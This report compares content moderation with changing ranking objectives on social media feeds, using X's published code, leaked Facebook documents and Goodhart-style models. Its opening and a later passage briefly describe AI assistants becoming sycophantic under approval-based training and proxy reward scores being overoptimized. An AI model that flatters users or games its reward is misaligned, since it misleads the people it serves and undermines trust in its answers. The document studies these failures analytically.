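# Content moderation or new ranking objectives: what social media's remedies teach about AI assistants trained on user approval

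## How social media feeds choose posts, and two ways to reduce the harm

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter) shows users when they open the app. Early feeds were mostly chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Large platforms now use a ranking system to set the order. This is usually engagement-based ranking, which first shows the posts that the user seems most likely to click, like, comment on, share or watch for a long time. Critics say this ranking spreads false and hostile material and keeps people on their phones longer than they would like.

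Platforms have tried two kinds of remedy. The first is content moderation, in which the platform acts on particular posts or accounts that it judges harmful. It may remove them, attach a warning or fact-check, or demote them by lowering their ranking score. The second is to change the ranking objective, the quantity that engineers build the ranking system to maximize, which changes the whole feed.

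Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT now face the same choice. They train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate an answer highly when it agrees with them. This can cause sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. A developer can screen or correct individual answers, which resembles moderation, or change what the training rewards, which resembles a new ranking objective. Social media companies have more than a decade of experience with that choice, much of it documented. It is uncertain how far that experience applies to assistants, partly because an assistant writes its own answers, while a feed selects posts that other people wrote.

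### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why feeds rank posts by engagement. A company may care about advertising revenue, or about users who are content and keep coming back, but nobody can trace those outcomes to the decision to show one post at one moment. The company can record clicks and likes immediately for every post, so it uses engagement as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what it cares about.

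X is a convenient example of how feeds choose posts because it publishes much of its code. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X published the code for the current system behind its main feed on January 20, 2026. X has revised the release several times since.

When a user opens the feed, the system first gathers candidates. X (2026) describes two main sources in the notes that accompany the code: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a search of the whole platform for posts that match the user's past engagement. Filters discard duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on the August 2026 code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts.

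A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions on each candidate post. X's notes of May 2026 list fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, muting its author and reporting it; JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August version. Narayanan writes that nearly all platforms try to work out how similar users engaged with similar posts. Past behavior is the most important input. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports that in Twitter's 2023 system, live reactions to a new post soon outweighed every other input, so the post's first few minutes shaped how widely it spread. The predictions are not very accurate for any one person. Narayanan notes that on most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended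 posts.

The system next turns the predictions into a single number for each post:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The sum covers all the actions on the list. The probability is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that this user will take the action on this post. The company sets the weight for each action, positive for a like and negative for a report. Facebook's score for meaningful social interactions (MSI), adopted in 2018, has the same form. It uses its own point values for likes, reactions, comments and reshares, and adjusts for how close the user is to the poster.

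*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists some of X's weights as of August 2026: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A report has a weight of −234, according to JOPR's reading of the same code. The table applies four of these weights to two imaginary posts, using invented probabilities.

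| Action | Weight | Friend's holiday photo: probability | Photo: points | Political jab: probability | Jab: points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.04% | −0.094 |
| Score | | | 0.107 | | 0.206 |

The jab scores much higher than the photo, even though the user is three times as likely to like the photo and four times as likely to report the jab. Most of the difference comes from replies.

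As JOPR explains, these weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take actions such as liking or reporting a post, and the formula doesn't count the likes or reports the post has already received. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be huge to affect the ranking. After the August release, many users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

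After adding up a post's score, X multiplies it by 0.625 if the post is the author's second in the same feed and by 0.4375 if it is the third, so that no single author fills the feed. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. The system then sorts the posts, keeps the top 50 and applies a separate set of visibility rules, which can let a post through, cover it with a warning screen or drop it. About 35 posts reach the user. The visibility rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the same post can be dropped from one user's feed and appear in another's.

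### Where each remedy acts

Suppose the political jab insults the other party's voters and the platform wants fewer people to see it. A moderator, or more often a classifier (a model that sorts posts into categories such as spam or hate speech), can flag it. The platform can then remove the post from the feed, whatever its score, or demote it by halving its score to 0.103, which puts it just below the photo. It can also leave the score unchanged and add a label that readers see with the post.

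The company could instead cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 1. The photo then scores 0.067 and the jab 0.046, so the photo moves above the jab without anyone having judged either post. But the change also lowers the ranking of a friend's question about where to eat, along with everything else that draws replies.

The effects of demotion can be hard to control because a small change can sharply reduce a post's reach. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and lowered the chance that each user would see it. A 10% reduction made almost no difference to the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. These figures come from a toy model, but the mechanism is general. A post that spreads by resharing needs each round of readers to pass it on to the next, so a modest cut in how many people see it can stop it from spreading.

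Besides adjusting the weights, engineers can redesign a feed by changing the list of predicted actions. YouTube used to rank videos by the likelihood of a click, which filled the site with misleading and sexualized thumbnails. In 2012, it switched to expected viewing time. Engineers can also replace the sorting rule. The simplest replacement is a chronological feed, which sorts posts by time alone. Another option is to rank posts by stated preference, meaning what people say they want when asked, rather than what their clicks suggest.

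Narayanan observes that platforms increasingly feed harm scores, such as the likelihood that a post is hate speech, into the ranking system, which makes moderation and recommendation harder to separate. This report counts a measure as moderation if it singles out posts or accounts as harmful, and as a new ranking objective if it applies one rule to everything in the feed.

By that test, demotion by a classifier is moderation, even though it works by lowering a post's score. Limits on resharing are redesign if they cover all posts, as when a company stops giving posts credit for reshares further down the chain, and moderation if they cover only flagged posts or groups. The fit is imperfect, because some reshare limits change the buttons and leave the objective alone. A source-quality score is redesign if it raises or lowers every publisher by degrees, and moderation if it only penalizes a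 list of offenders.

A recent measure at X shows that moderation and ranking changes can be hard to tell apart. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the newest code, the commentator Mick describes labels for posts that fish for replies. A labeled post gets no points for predicted replies. This is moderation because the label applies to individual posts, but the penalty removes a term from the ranking formula. Mick could not confirm that the measure was fully switched on.

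The opposite case is a formula that subtracts a toxicity score from every post's total. It counts as redesign here because reducing hostility becomes part of the objective for ranking all posts, but it could also reasonably be called mass demotion.

### The harms and how researchers measure them

Checking every post for misinformation is rarely practical, so many researchers rate the publisher instead. Moehring's study of news on Reddit, for example, measures an article's quality by its publisher's credibility rating. By that measure, a false story in a respected newspaper scores higher than an accurate one on a disreputable site.

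Researchers measure hostility both in posts and in people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues look at whether tweets are angry, partisan or hostile to the other side. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a field experiment with alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) use automated scores for traits such as insult and moral outrage. The usual measure of hostility in people is affective polarization, the gap between someone's feelings toward their own political party and toward the other. Survey participants rate each party from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer", and researchers subtract one rating from the other. Making a feed less hostile does not necessarily reduce affective polarization.

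Compulsive use is harder to measure, because the obvious metric, time spent, doesn't distinguish an hour that someone enjoyed from an hour that they regret. Time spent is also a measure of commercial success. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists session length, engagement and return visits among the outcomes that companies tune their feeds to maximize because they can sell users' attention to advertisers.

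Researchers mostly measure the remaining problem, low satisfaction, by asking users. Stray and colleagues surveyed participants about good and bad experiences on the platforms, and also placed a single survey question in their feeds each week. People can use a platform more without being more satisfied with it. In a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee wrote that usage drops immediately when the company turns ranking off, but argued that ranking had made friendships on the site shallower and discouraged personal posts. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

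### The evidence and its weak points

That presentation is one of the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former product manager Frances Haugen gave to the US Congress in 2021. The documents include results of tests on real users that no outsider could have run, but they are a partial record. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, published 37 of the files and calls the view they offer "unfiltered, if fragmented". It withheld two parts of a series on the MSI metric because of sensitive information. One company's results may not hold elsewhere, though a contributor to a paper on other ranking signals said in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* that many companies had found the same things as Facebook.

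Theory and simulation can show that an effect is possible, and why, but their estimates of its size depend on the modeler's assumptions. Outside studies of moderation look at real bans, removals and labels. Platforms tend to take these steps during a crisis, when much else is changing too, so their effects are hard to isolate. Experiments on labels avoid this problem by assigning labels at random, but often do so in a survey, where people read headlines more attentively than they would while scrolling.

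In an audit, outsiders study what a deployed system shows or does. They can compare an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one or with what users say they want. Audits show what the ranking selects, but much less about how months of using the feed affect a person. Published code does not replace audits. When Twitter first released its code in 2023, Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that the trained models and the data were missing, so outsiders could not run the system to see why a given tweet rose or sank. Even the weights had to be published separately. The company never updated that release, according to Social Media Today, and researchers made similar complaints about the January 2026 code in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X has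 since added a small trained model and the code that limits a post's visibility. These additions help, but code cannot show how users and ranking influence each other over time.

Randomized experiments are the best evidence on cause and effect, because chance alone decides who gets which feed. Their main weakness is that they change the feeds of only some users while the rest of the platform stays the same, so the people who write posts have no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues used a browser extension, which did not change the feeds on participants' phones. They expect larger effects if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone, but their design could not test this. Participants also drop out of such experiments. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 were in the final sample, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign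 that those who left differed from those who stayed.

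## Why optimizing for engagement goes wrong, and what each remedy can do in theory

A company that ranks posts by engagement assumes that people mostly click on what is good for them. This section covers four explanations for why that assumption fails: noise in the measure, the appeal of posts that nearly break the rules, users who can't stop scrolling, and authors who adapt to the ranking. The choice of remedy depends on the problem, because moderation can help with some of these and do almost nothing about others.

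### Noise in the measure

Suppose each post has a value U to the user, which the company can't observe, and an engagement score P, which it can. The score is the value plus an error:

P = U + E

The error E covers everything that draws clicks without doing the user any good, such as a misleading headline. We assume that U and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, so a post with U = 0 is average.

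To work out how good a post with a given score is likely to be, look for a number k that makes U − kP uncorrelated with P. The covariance of U and P is var(U), because E is independent of U. The variance of P is var(U) + var(E). So

cov(U − kP, P) = var(U) − k × (var(U) + var(E))

This is zero when k = var(U) / (var(U) + var(E)). For jointly normal variables, zero correlation means independence, so the score carries no information about the remainder U − kP, which averages zero at every score. Therefore

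expected U at score P = P × var(U) / (var(U) + var(E))

If var(U) is 1 and var(E) is 3, the fraction is 1/4, so on average a quarter of any score is value and the rest is error. The table shows what happens in this case when the system picks the top-scoring post from larger and larger pools.

| Posts in the pool | Top post's average score | Its average value | Average value if the company could rank by U |
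| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

Selecting from a larger pool does help, since the best-scoring post of 1,000 is about twice as valuable as the best-scoring post of 10. But the score rises four times as fast as the value, so a company that watches only engagement will greatly overestimate its progress. A better measure can increase value more than a bigger pool can. If the company cuts var(E) from 3 to 1, the top post of 100 has an average value of 1.77, which is higher than that of the top post of 1,000 under the noisier score.

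Under the formula, expected value rises with the score at every level, so the formula does not show that engagement ranking harms anyone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained against an imperfect proxy score, derives the same formula and notes this consequence. In its experiments, the true score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, so simple noise could not have been the only problem.

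Harm becomes possible when one of the two assumptions fails. Normality fails when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines this case, in which the posts at the very top may be there almost entirely because of error. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the value has, value and score become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and selecting more strictly does damage. The paper's rule of thumb is that even if score and value have an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. X shows a user about 35 posts out of a few thousand, which is roughly the top 1%.

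It is unclear whether engagement scores have errors like that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a recommender and its users can produce them, but their evidence is a very simple simulation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined the models that score AI assistants' answers during training and found errors consistent with light tails.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because what makes a post clickable may also make it worse. If U and E have covariance c, the fraction becomes (var(U) + c) / (var(U) + var(E) + 2c). With the variances above and c = −1.5, it equals −0.5, so posts with higher scores are worse on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that for normal variables this reversal can't happen if value varies more than error, but it is possible here because error varies more.

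*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that noise alone is the easiest kind of proxy failure to correct, because one can shrink each score toward the average. In a feed this helps only if some signals are noisier than others, since shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) worked out the best weights for that case. To weight an action, they divide how well it separates good posts from bad ones by the variance of the system's prediction of that action. If a like is twice as informative as a click but its prediction has four times the variance, the like should get half the click's weight. When they applied the method to about 70 million links shared on Facebook, the weights also reduced misinformation, which they had not set out to do.

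### Posts just inside the rules

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described one way clicks can fail to reflect value in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, a note of November 15, 2018. He wrote that people engage more with a post the closer it gets to breaking the rules, "no matter where we draw the lines", even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. The company had seen this with news, revealing photos, and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech.

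Zuckerberg argued that tightening the rules, the obvious response, leaves the incentive in place, and that Facebook should instead reduce the reach of borderline posts, by more the closer they come to the line. The invented numbers below illustrate the difference, giving the reactions a post collects at each level of sensationalism when the rules originally forbid anything above 8. For each level above 4, the weak penalty cuts a post's reach by 2.5 percentage points and the strong penalty cuts it by 20 percentage points.

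| Sensationalism | Original rules | Line moved to 6 | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 | 146 | 120 |
| 6 | 160 | 160 | 152 | 96 |
| 7 | 170 | 0 | 157 | 68 |
| 8 | 180 | 0 | 162 | 36 |

When the line moves to 6, an author who wants reactions still does best by writing right up to it. Removing posts at levels 7 and 8 is some improvement, but readers may be drawn to whatever is barely allowed, in which case posts at level 6 would soon get the 180 reactions that posts at level 8 used to get. Zuckerberg's note has no data to show whether this happens.

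The author does best at level 4 under the strong penalty, but still does best at level 8 under the weak one. A penalty works only if reach falls by a larger percentage than engagement rises. In this table, banning everything above level 4 would give authors the same incentive as the strong penalty, but it would also delete a lot of material that few people would want banned. Demotion is attractive mainly because a platform can apply it to posts that are well short of breaking its rules.

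Demotion of this kind is moderation, so moderation can do more than clean up after the fact. If the demotion policy is strong enough, the classifier works, and authors notice, it changes their incentives, as a new ranking objective does.

Zuckerberg's claim that people dislike these posts probably holds for some kinds and not others. In *Ranking by Engagement*, an essay for the Integrity Institute, a network of people who have worked on platform safety, Cunningham (2023) separates low-quality posts, such as clickbait and scams, from "sensitive" ones, such as nudity, abuse and extreme partisanship. Demoting low-quality posts typically helps retention, meaning that more users keep coming back. Demoting sensitive posts often hurts it, and users often say they like such posts. On this account, promoting clickbait is mostly a mistake that a platform benefits from fixing, but demoting hostile posts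 may override what users want.

Cunningham also points out that a ranking system that already penalizes low-quality posts shows only the most engaging of them. Low quality will therefore correlate with high engagement among the posts people see, even if the two are unrelated in the full pool. The same effect could exaggerate Zuckerberg's curve. It is less of a concern for the revealing photos, because Zuckerberg says they drew more engagement before Facebook began to penalize them.

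### Users who can't stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. A platform can make the same mistake, even without a profit motive, by treating what people do as evidence of what they want.

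Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's benefit. The user looks at posts one at a time. A post is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested, and the time it takes could have gone to something else worth W. After each post, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it. But each post also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next post whether or not the reflective self wants to. The authors call p "moreishness".

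A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1 − p) posts. In the wanted part the user gains v − W per post, and in the unwanted part the user loses W per post:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all this, and doesn't open the app if the benefit would be negative.

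Let W = 1, v = 1.2 and q = 0.9. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user reads 10 posts and gains 2. At p = 1/2, the user reads 11 posts and gains 1. At p = 2/3, the user reads 12 posts and gains nothing, and if p goes any higher, the user quits. As p rises, the company sees engagement climb by 20% and then drop to zero without warning. If the company had instead kept p at zero and raised q to 11/12 by finding posts that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, the session would also have lasted 12 posts, but the user would have gained 2.4.

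Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit. But moreish content isn't always bad. If moreish posts are also more valuable, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point, then diverge. Engagement is a reasonable guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

The model rests on the value judgment that the reflective self is the one that counts. This is easier to accept for someone who wants to quit gambling than for someone who says they want foreign news but enjoys reading gossip. There is also some evidence against the bleakest version. Cunningham reports that engagement-ranked feeds typically raise the number of long-term daily users by 1% to 9% compared with unranked ones. In the model, people come back only if they expect to benefit, so ranking would have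 to be doing some of them good. But habit could also bring people back, and the model leaves out how addiction changes what a person later wants.

Moderation can do little here, since the eleventh post in a session may be as harmless as the first. Changing what the company measures and rewards could help. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how they feel after a session. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then declines, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the company should rely less on time spent. They also suggest putting breaks into the feed, because a break works like a post with very low moreishness and gives the reflective self a chance to leave.

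### What authors learn to post

All of this takes the supply of posts as given. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that authors also learn from the ranking which messages spread, and over time they change what is available for everyone to read. Clementson thinks this can explain how the risks could be serious even though experiments on readers have had mixed results. Changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds in 2020 had no measurable effect on several political attitudes, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved users toward more conservative positions. We can learn little about supply from either kind of result, because such experiments leave authors' incentives unchanged.

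Clementson's article is a commentary, so support for the mechanism has to come from elsewhere. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who choose how much effort to put into quality and how much into clickbait tricks. Both raise engagement, but users dislike the tricks and won't consume a post if they would be better off leaving. If the posts are fixed, ranking by engagement produces the most engagement possible. Once creators adapt their posts to the ranking, it can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. It can also leave users worse off than if the platform recommended acceptable posts at random, which would give creators no reason to add tricks.

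In the same model, trying to fix the problem by making tricks harder can lower average quality. Creators who use tricks probably have to add quality to keep users from leaving, so those who use fewer tricks can add less. Quality and tricks should then tend to appear in the same posts, and Immorlica and colleagues found that pattern in Twitter data.

Milli, Pierson and Garg reach a milder conclusion. In their model, two producers compete for one user and put equal effort into manipulation, so the efforts cancel out and the user sees the same ranking as before. Only the producers lose. The conclusions differ because manipulation in this model leaves the value of the item unchanged, whereas in the clickbait model tricks make the post worse. Clementson's argument therefore depends on authors changing the substance of what they publish, not only its presentation. That seems plausible for politics,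 since European parties complained that they had to become more negative after Facebook adopted MSI.

The supply of content can also get worse without any author learning anything. Cunningham imagines honest publishers, who run their most clickable true headlines, and dishonest ones, who run their most clickable headlines whether true or not. The most clickable headlines will then be disproportionately false. Readers become more skeptical of tempting headlines, but the pattern persists because they can't perfectly distinguish the two kinds of publisher. Moderation is a good remedy here because removing the false stories makes readers better off. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio study another loop, between what users do and what the ranking shows them, and find that giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation.

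A new ranking objective probably can't remove the incentive to sensationalize. As Zuckerberg pointed out, tabloids have relied on sensational stories for more than a century. Even when followers use a chronological feed, authors can still see which of their posts get the most likes.

### New proxies and urgent posts

One objection is that any replacement for engagement is another proxy. Milli, Pierson and Garg treat the predicted rate of every action as the sum of the post's true value, the user's bias toward that action, random error and the producer's manipulation. Changing the weights on these actions changes the mixture but doesn't isolate the true value. When YouTube replaced clicks with viewing time in 2012, clicks fell at first and retention later rose, according to Cunningham, so the change seems to have been an improvement. It also gave creators a reason to make videos that are hard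 to stop watching. Surveys are flawed too, since people often rate misinformation as "informative".

This is a good reason to expect disappointment from a new objective, but it doesn't justify keeping the old one, because some proxies are much less noisy or harder to manipulate than others. It also affects how a company should test a new objective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that tests on fixed data can't reveal what happens once a deployed system changes its surroundings. For example, a formula that does very well on last year's posts may do worse on posts people write to exploit it.

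The other reply is that some posts need individual decisions, whatever the ranking objective is. A death threat does harm even if only one person reads it, so ranking it low is not enough, and illegal material has to come down even if nobody engages with it. Some posts also need a quick human response, which no choice of ranking weights could provide. Zuckerberg wrote in a note that after a user livestreamed a suicide, Facebook trained systems to flag posts that suggested a risk of self-harm, and staff usually responded within minutes. In the year before the note, this helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people.

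But judging posts one by one produces a lot of mistakes. In 2018, Facebook's reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases for some types of content. They reviewed over two million items a day, so if that rate had held for all content, they would have made more than 200,000 mistakes daily.

### What each account predicts

If harm comes mainly from a limited set of posts and accounts, removing or demoting them should reduce people's exposure to it, and similar material should not take their place. If the deeper problem is that ranking rewards sensational posts, authors will probably replace the banned material with posts that only just comply with the new rules. Demoting these borderline posts should discourage authors from writing them only if it reduces the posts' reach by more than sensationalism increases it.

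Chronological feeds can test the noise explanation. Ordering posts by time doesn't select for value, so the average post shown would be worth 0 on the first table's scale, compared with 1.25 for the highest-scoring of 100 posts. If noise is the only thing wrong with engagement, people who switch to a chronological feed should be less satisfied. If engagement favors moreish or harmful posts, people who switch should spend less time on the platform and be at least as satisfied.

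A better ranking objective should reduce harms that no moderator could trace to a single post, such as time users regret spending on the platform. It will probably reduce engagement somewhat at first, though it need not reduce retention. It should do little about threats and other rare, severe harms.

The predictions about authors are the hardest to test because they involve opposite trends over time. If authors learn to write for the new objective in good faith, its benefits should grow in the months after a platform adopts it for everyone and exceed those found in experiments on individual readers. If authors learn to game it, the benefits should be largest in the first weeks and then shrink.

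## Leaked Facebook tests of changes to the ranking formula

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking objective for everyone at once. This gave authors a reason to write differently, which small experiments on readers don't do. The leaked documents record what Facebook's researchers found afterwards, the corrections they tested, and one correction that Zuckerberg would not extend. The documents are much better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

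### How Facebook set the points

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people had been writing fewer personal posts for years. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on the leaked documents, reports that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether. The teams that studied the decline never found a definite cause, but they suspected that video and other professional material contributed.

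Facebook responded by ranking posts for meaningful social interactions (MSI). In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced that the feed would favor posts that start conversations. Zuckerberg told users that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and justified the change with research that found passive viewing worse for well-being than contact with other people. Staff also discussed a commercial motive. "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them," an employee said in an internal training video.

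*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's article for CNN, describes how Facebook took a little over a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Analysts also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments to estimate how many extra posts people would write in response.

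The main point values for the first half of 2018 were:

| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant roughly that the text had at least five different words, though a message or reshare also qualified if it included a photo or video. Accounts differ on the points for smaller items. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* gives 15 points for an ordinary comment, and the articles give different values for a reply to an event invitation. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

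The surveys and experiments were about what feedback means to the people who give and receive it, and whether it encourages them to post again. That is a sensible way to value a comment on a friend's holiday photo. It is little help in judging what an argument under a news story is worth to its readers, but the 30 points applied there too. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, made a related criticism when she told Metz that the document on the weights didn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

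A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a "significant amount" of internal and external research had led to MSI, and that the company had tested it at several strengths before launch. She also said MSI was not a "sea change", because ranking already used likes, comments and shares.

### Two invented posts

Suppose post A is a photo of a new puppy. It draws 100 likes, 5 "love" reactions and 1 comment. Post B is about a local political row, and draws 20 likes, 20 emoji reactions, of which 18 are angry, and 10 comments. If every comment is long enough to be significant, and we ignore closeness for now, the 2018 points give

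A = 100 × 1 + 5 × 5 + 1 × 30 = 155

B = 20 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 420

The table shows what happens if Facebook gives no points for angry reactions, cuts a comment to 5 points, or does both.

| Points | Post A | Post B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in 2018 | 155 | 420 |
| Angry reactions worth 0 | 155 | 330 |
| Comments worth 5 | 130 | 170 |
| Both changes | 130 | 80 |

Neither change alone would rank the puppy post (post A) above post B. Most of post B's points come from comments, so even with anger reactions worth zero points, Facebook would have to cut a comment from 30 points to about 10 before post A ranked first.

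The multiplier for closeness can change this result. If all the activity on post A comes from friends, with a multiplier of 1, and all the activity on post B comes from strangers, B's 420 points shrink to 126 and A ranks higher under the original values. So the formula could favor a friend's photo over a stranger's provocation, as Facebook said it was meant to. But publishers and political parties compete largely with each other, for comments from people who mostly don't know one another. The same multiplier applies to all their posts, so it doesn't change their order, and the public post that starts the biggest argument still ranks first.

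The posts and the comment value of 5 are invented. MSI was also a goal metric, which Facebook used to judge its product teams' success by counting past interactions. The live ranking system predicted each viewer's interactions and had its own weights, which were related to these points but not identical.

### More interaction, angrier public posts

The leaks conflict on whether people spent less time on Facebook after the change. Hagey and Horwitz report that they spent less, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and that in tests in August 2018 comments fell more slowly and the figures for daily users were mostly better. Metz cites an internal note from November 2019, according to which the time people spent looking at their feeds rose during 2018, along with likes, comments, daily users and revenue. The two accounts may rest on different tests or different measures, since time in the feed is only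 part of time on Facebook. In both, people interacted more than they would have without the change.

The commercial benefits were uneven and may not have lasted. In April 2018, Facebook found that MSI was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and by the end of September the company was mixing more video into the ranking in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer made people open the app more often. This would be expected if authors had learned to exploit the formula, but also if the novelty had worn off.

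Users were less happy than the interaction figures suggested. Facebook's data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. Researchers found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances, but Hagey and Horwitz write that the effects of weighting comments and reshares outweighed these benefits. This fits the arithmetic above, in which closeness helps friends' posts but does not reduce competition among public ones.

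Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about that competition in the fall of 2018. A BuzzFeed post about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. If all those comments were significant, they counted for as much as 480,000 likes before the closeness multiplier. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had a motive to complain, because its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But in November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and saw a similar pattern at 13 other publishers. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, since a provocative story could attract both, but the pattern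 does mean that provocation brought publishers more clicks.

Political parties made the same complaint. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

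The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behavior, and a party that has turned nasty has a reason to blame Facebook. There was also no comparison group, because Facebook had changed the formula for everybody. Hagey and Horwitz mention an outside firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which could easily explain the increase. The complaints are stronger evidence together than separately, because parties in several countries described the same incentive that the formula's points created, and some of them admitted to unflattering behavior.

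### Taking points away from anger

Facebook rewarded emoji reactions in ranking even before it adopted MSI. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reports that from 2017 onward the ranking system counted an emoji reaction as five likes. An employee asked whether this would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the article. A Facebook researcher wrote in November 2019 that shares and "haha" reactions were also much more common on such posts.

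An internal memo of January 2020 recorded a cut in the angry reaction's weight from 5 points to 1.5, and that September Facebook reduced it to zero. Staff had also considered 0.5, and they chose partly by which figure would be easier to defend in public, after consulting the communications department. In the same round of changes, the company planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

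After the cut to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. This is the most encouraging result in the leaks, because the change applied to every post, required nobody to decide which posts were false, and apparently had no drawback. The published accounts don't give the size of each reduction. In the invented example, the cut to 1.5 would lower post B's score from 420 points to 357, and the cut to zero would lower it to 330, still more than twice the puppy post's score.

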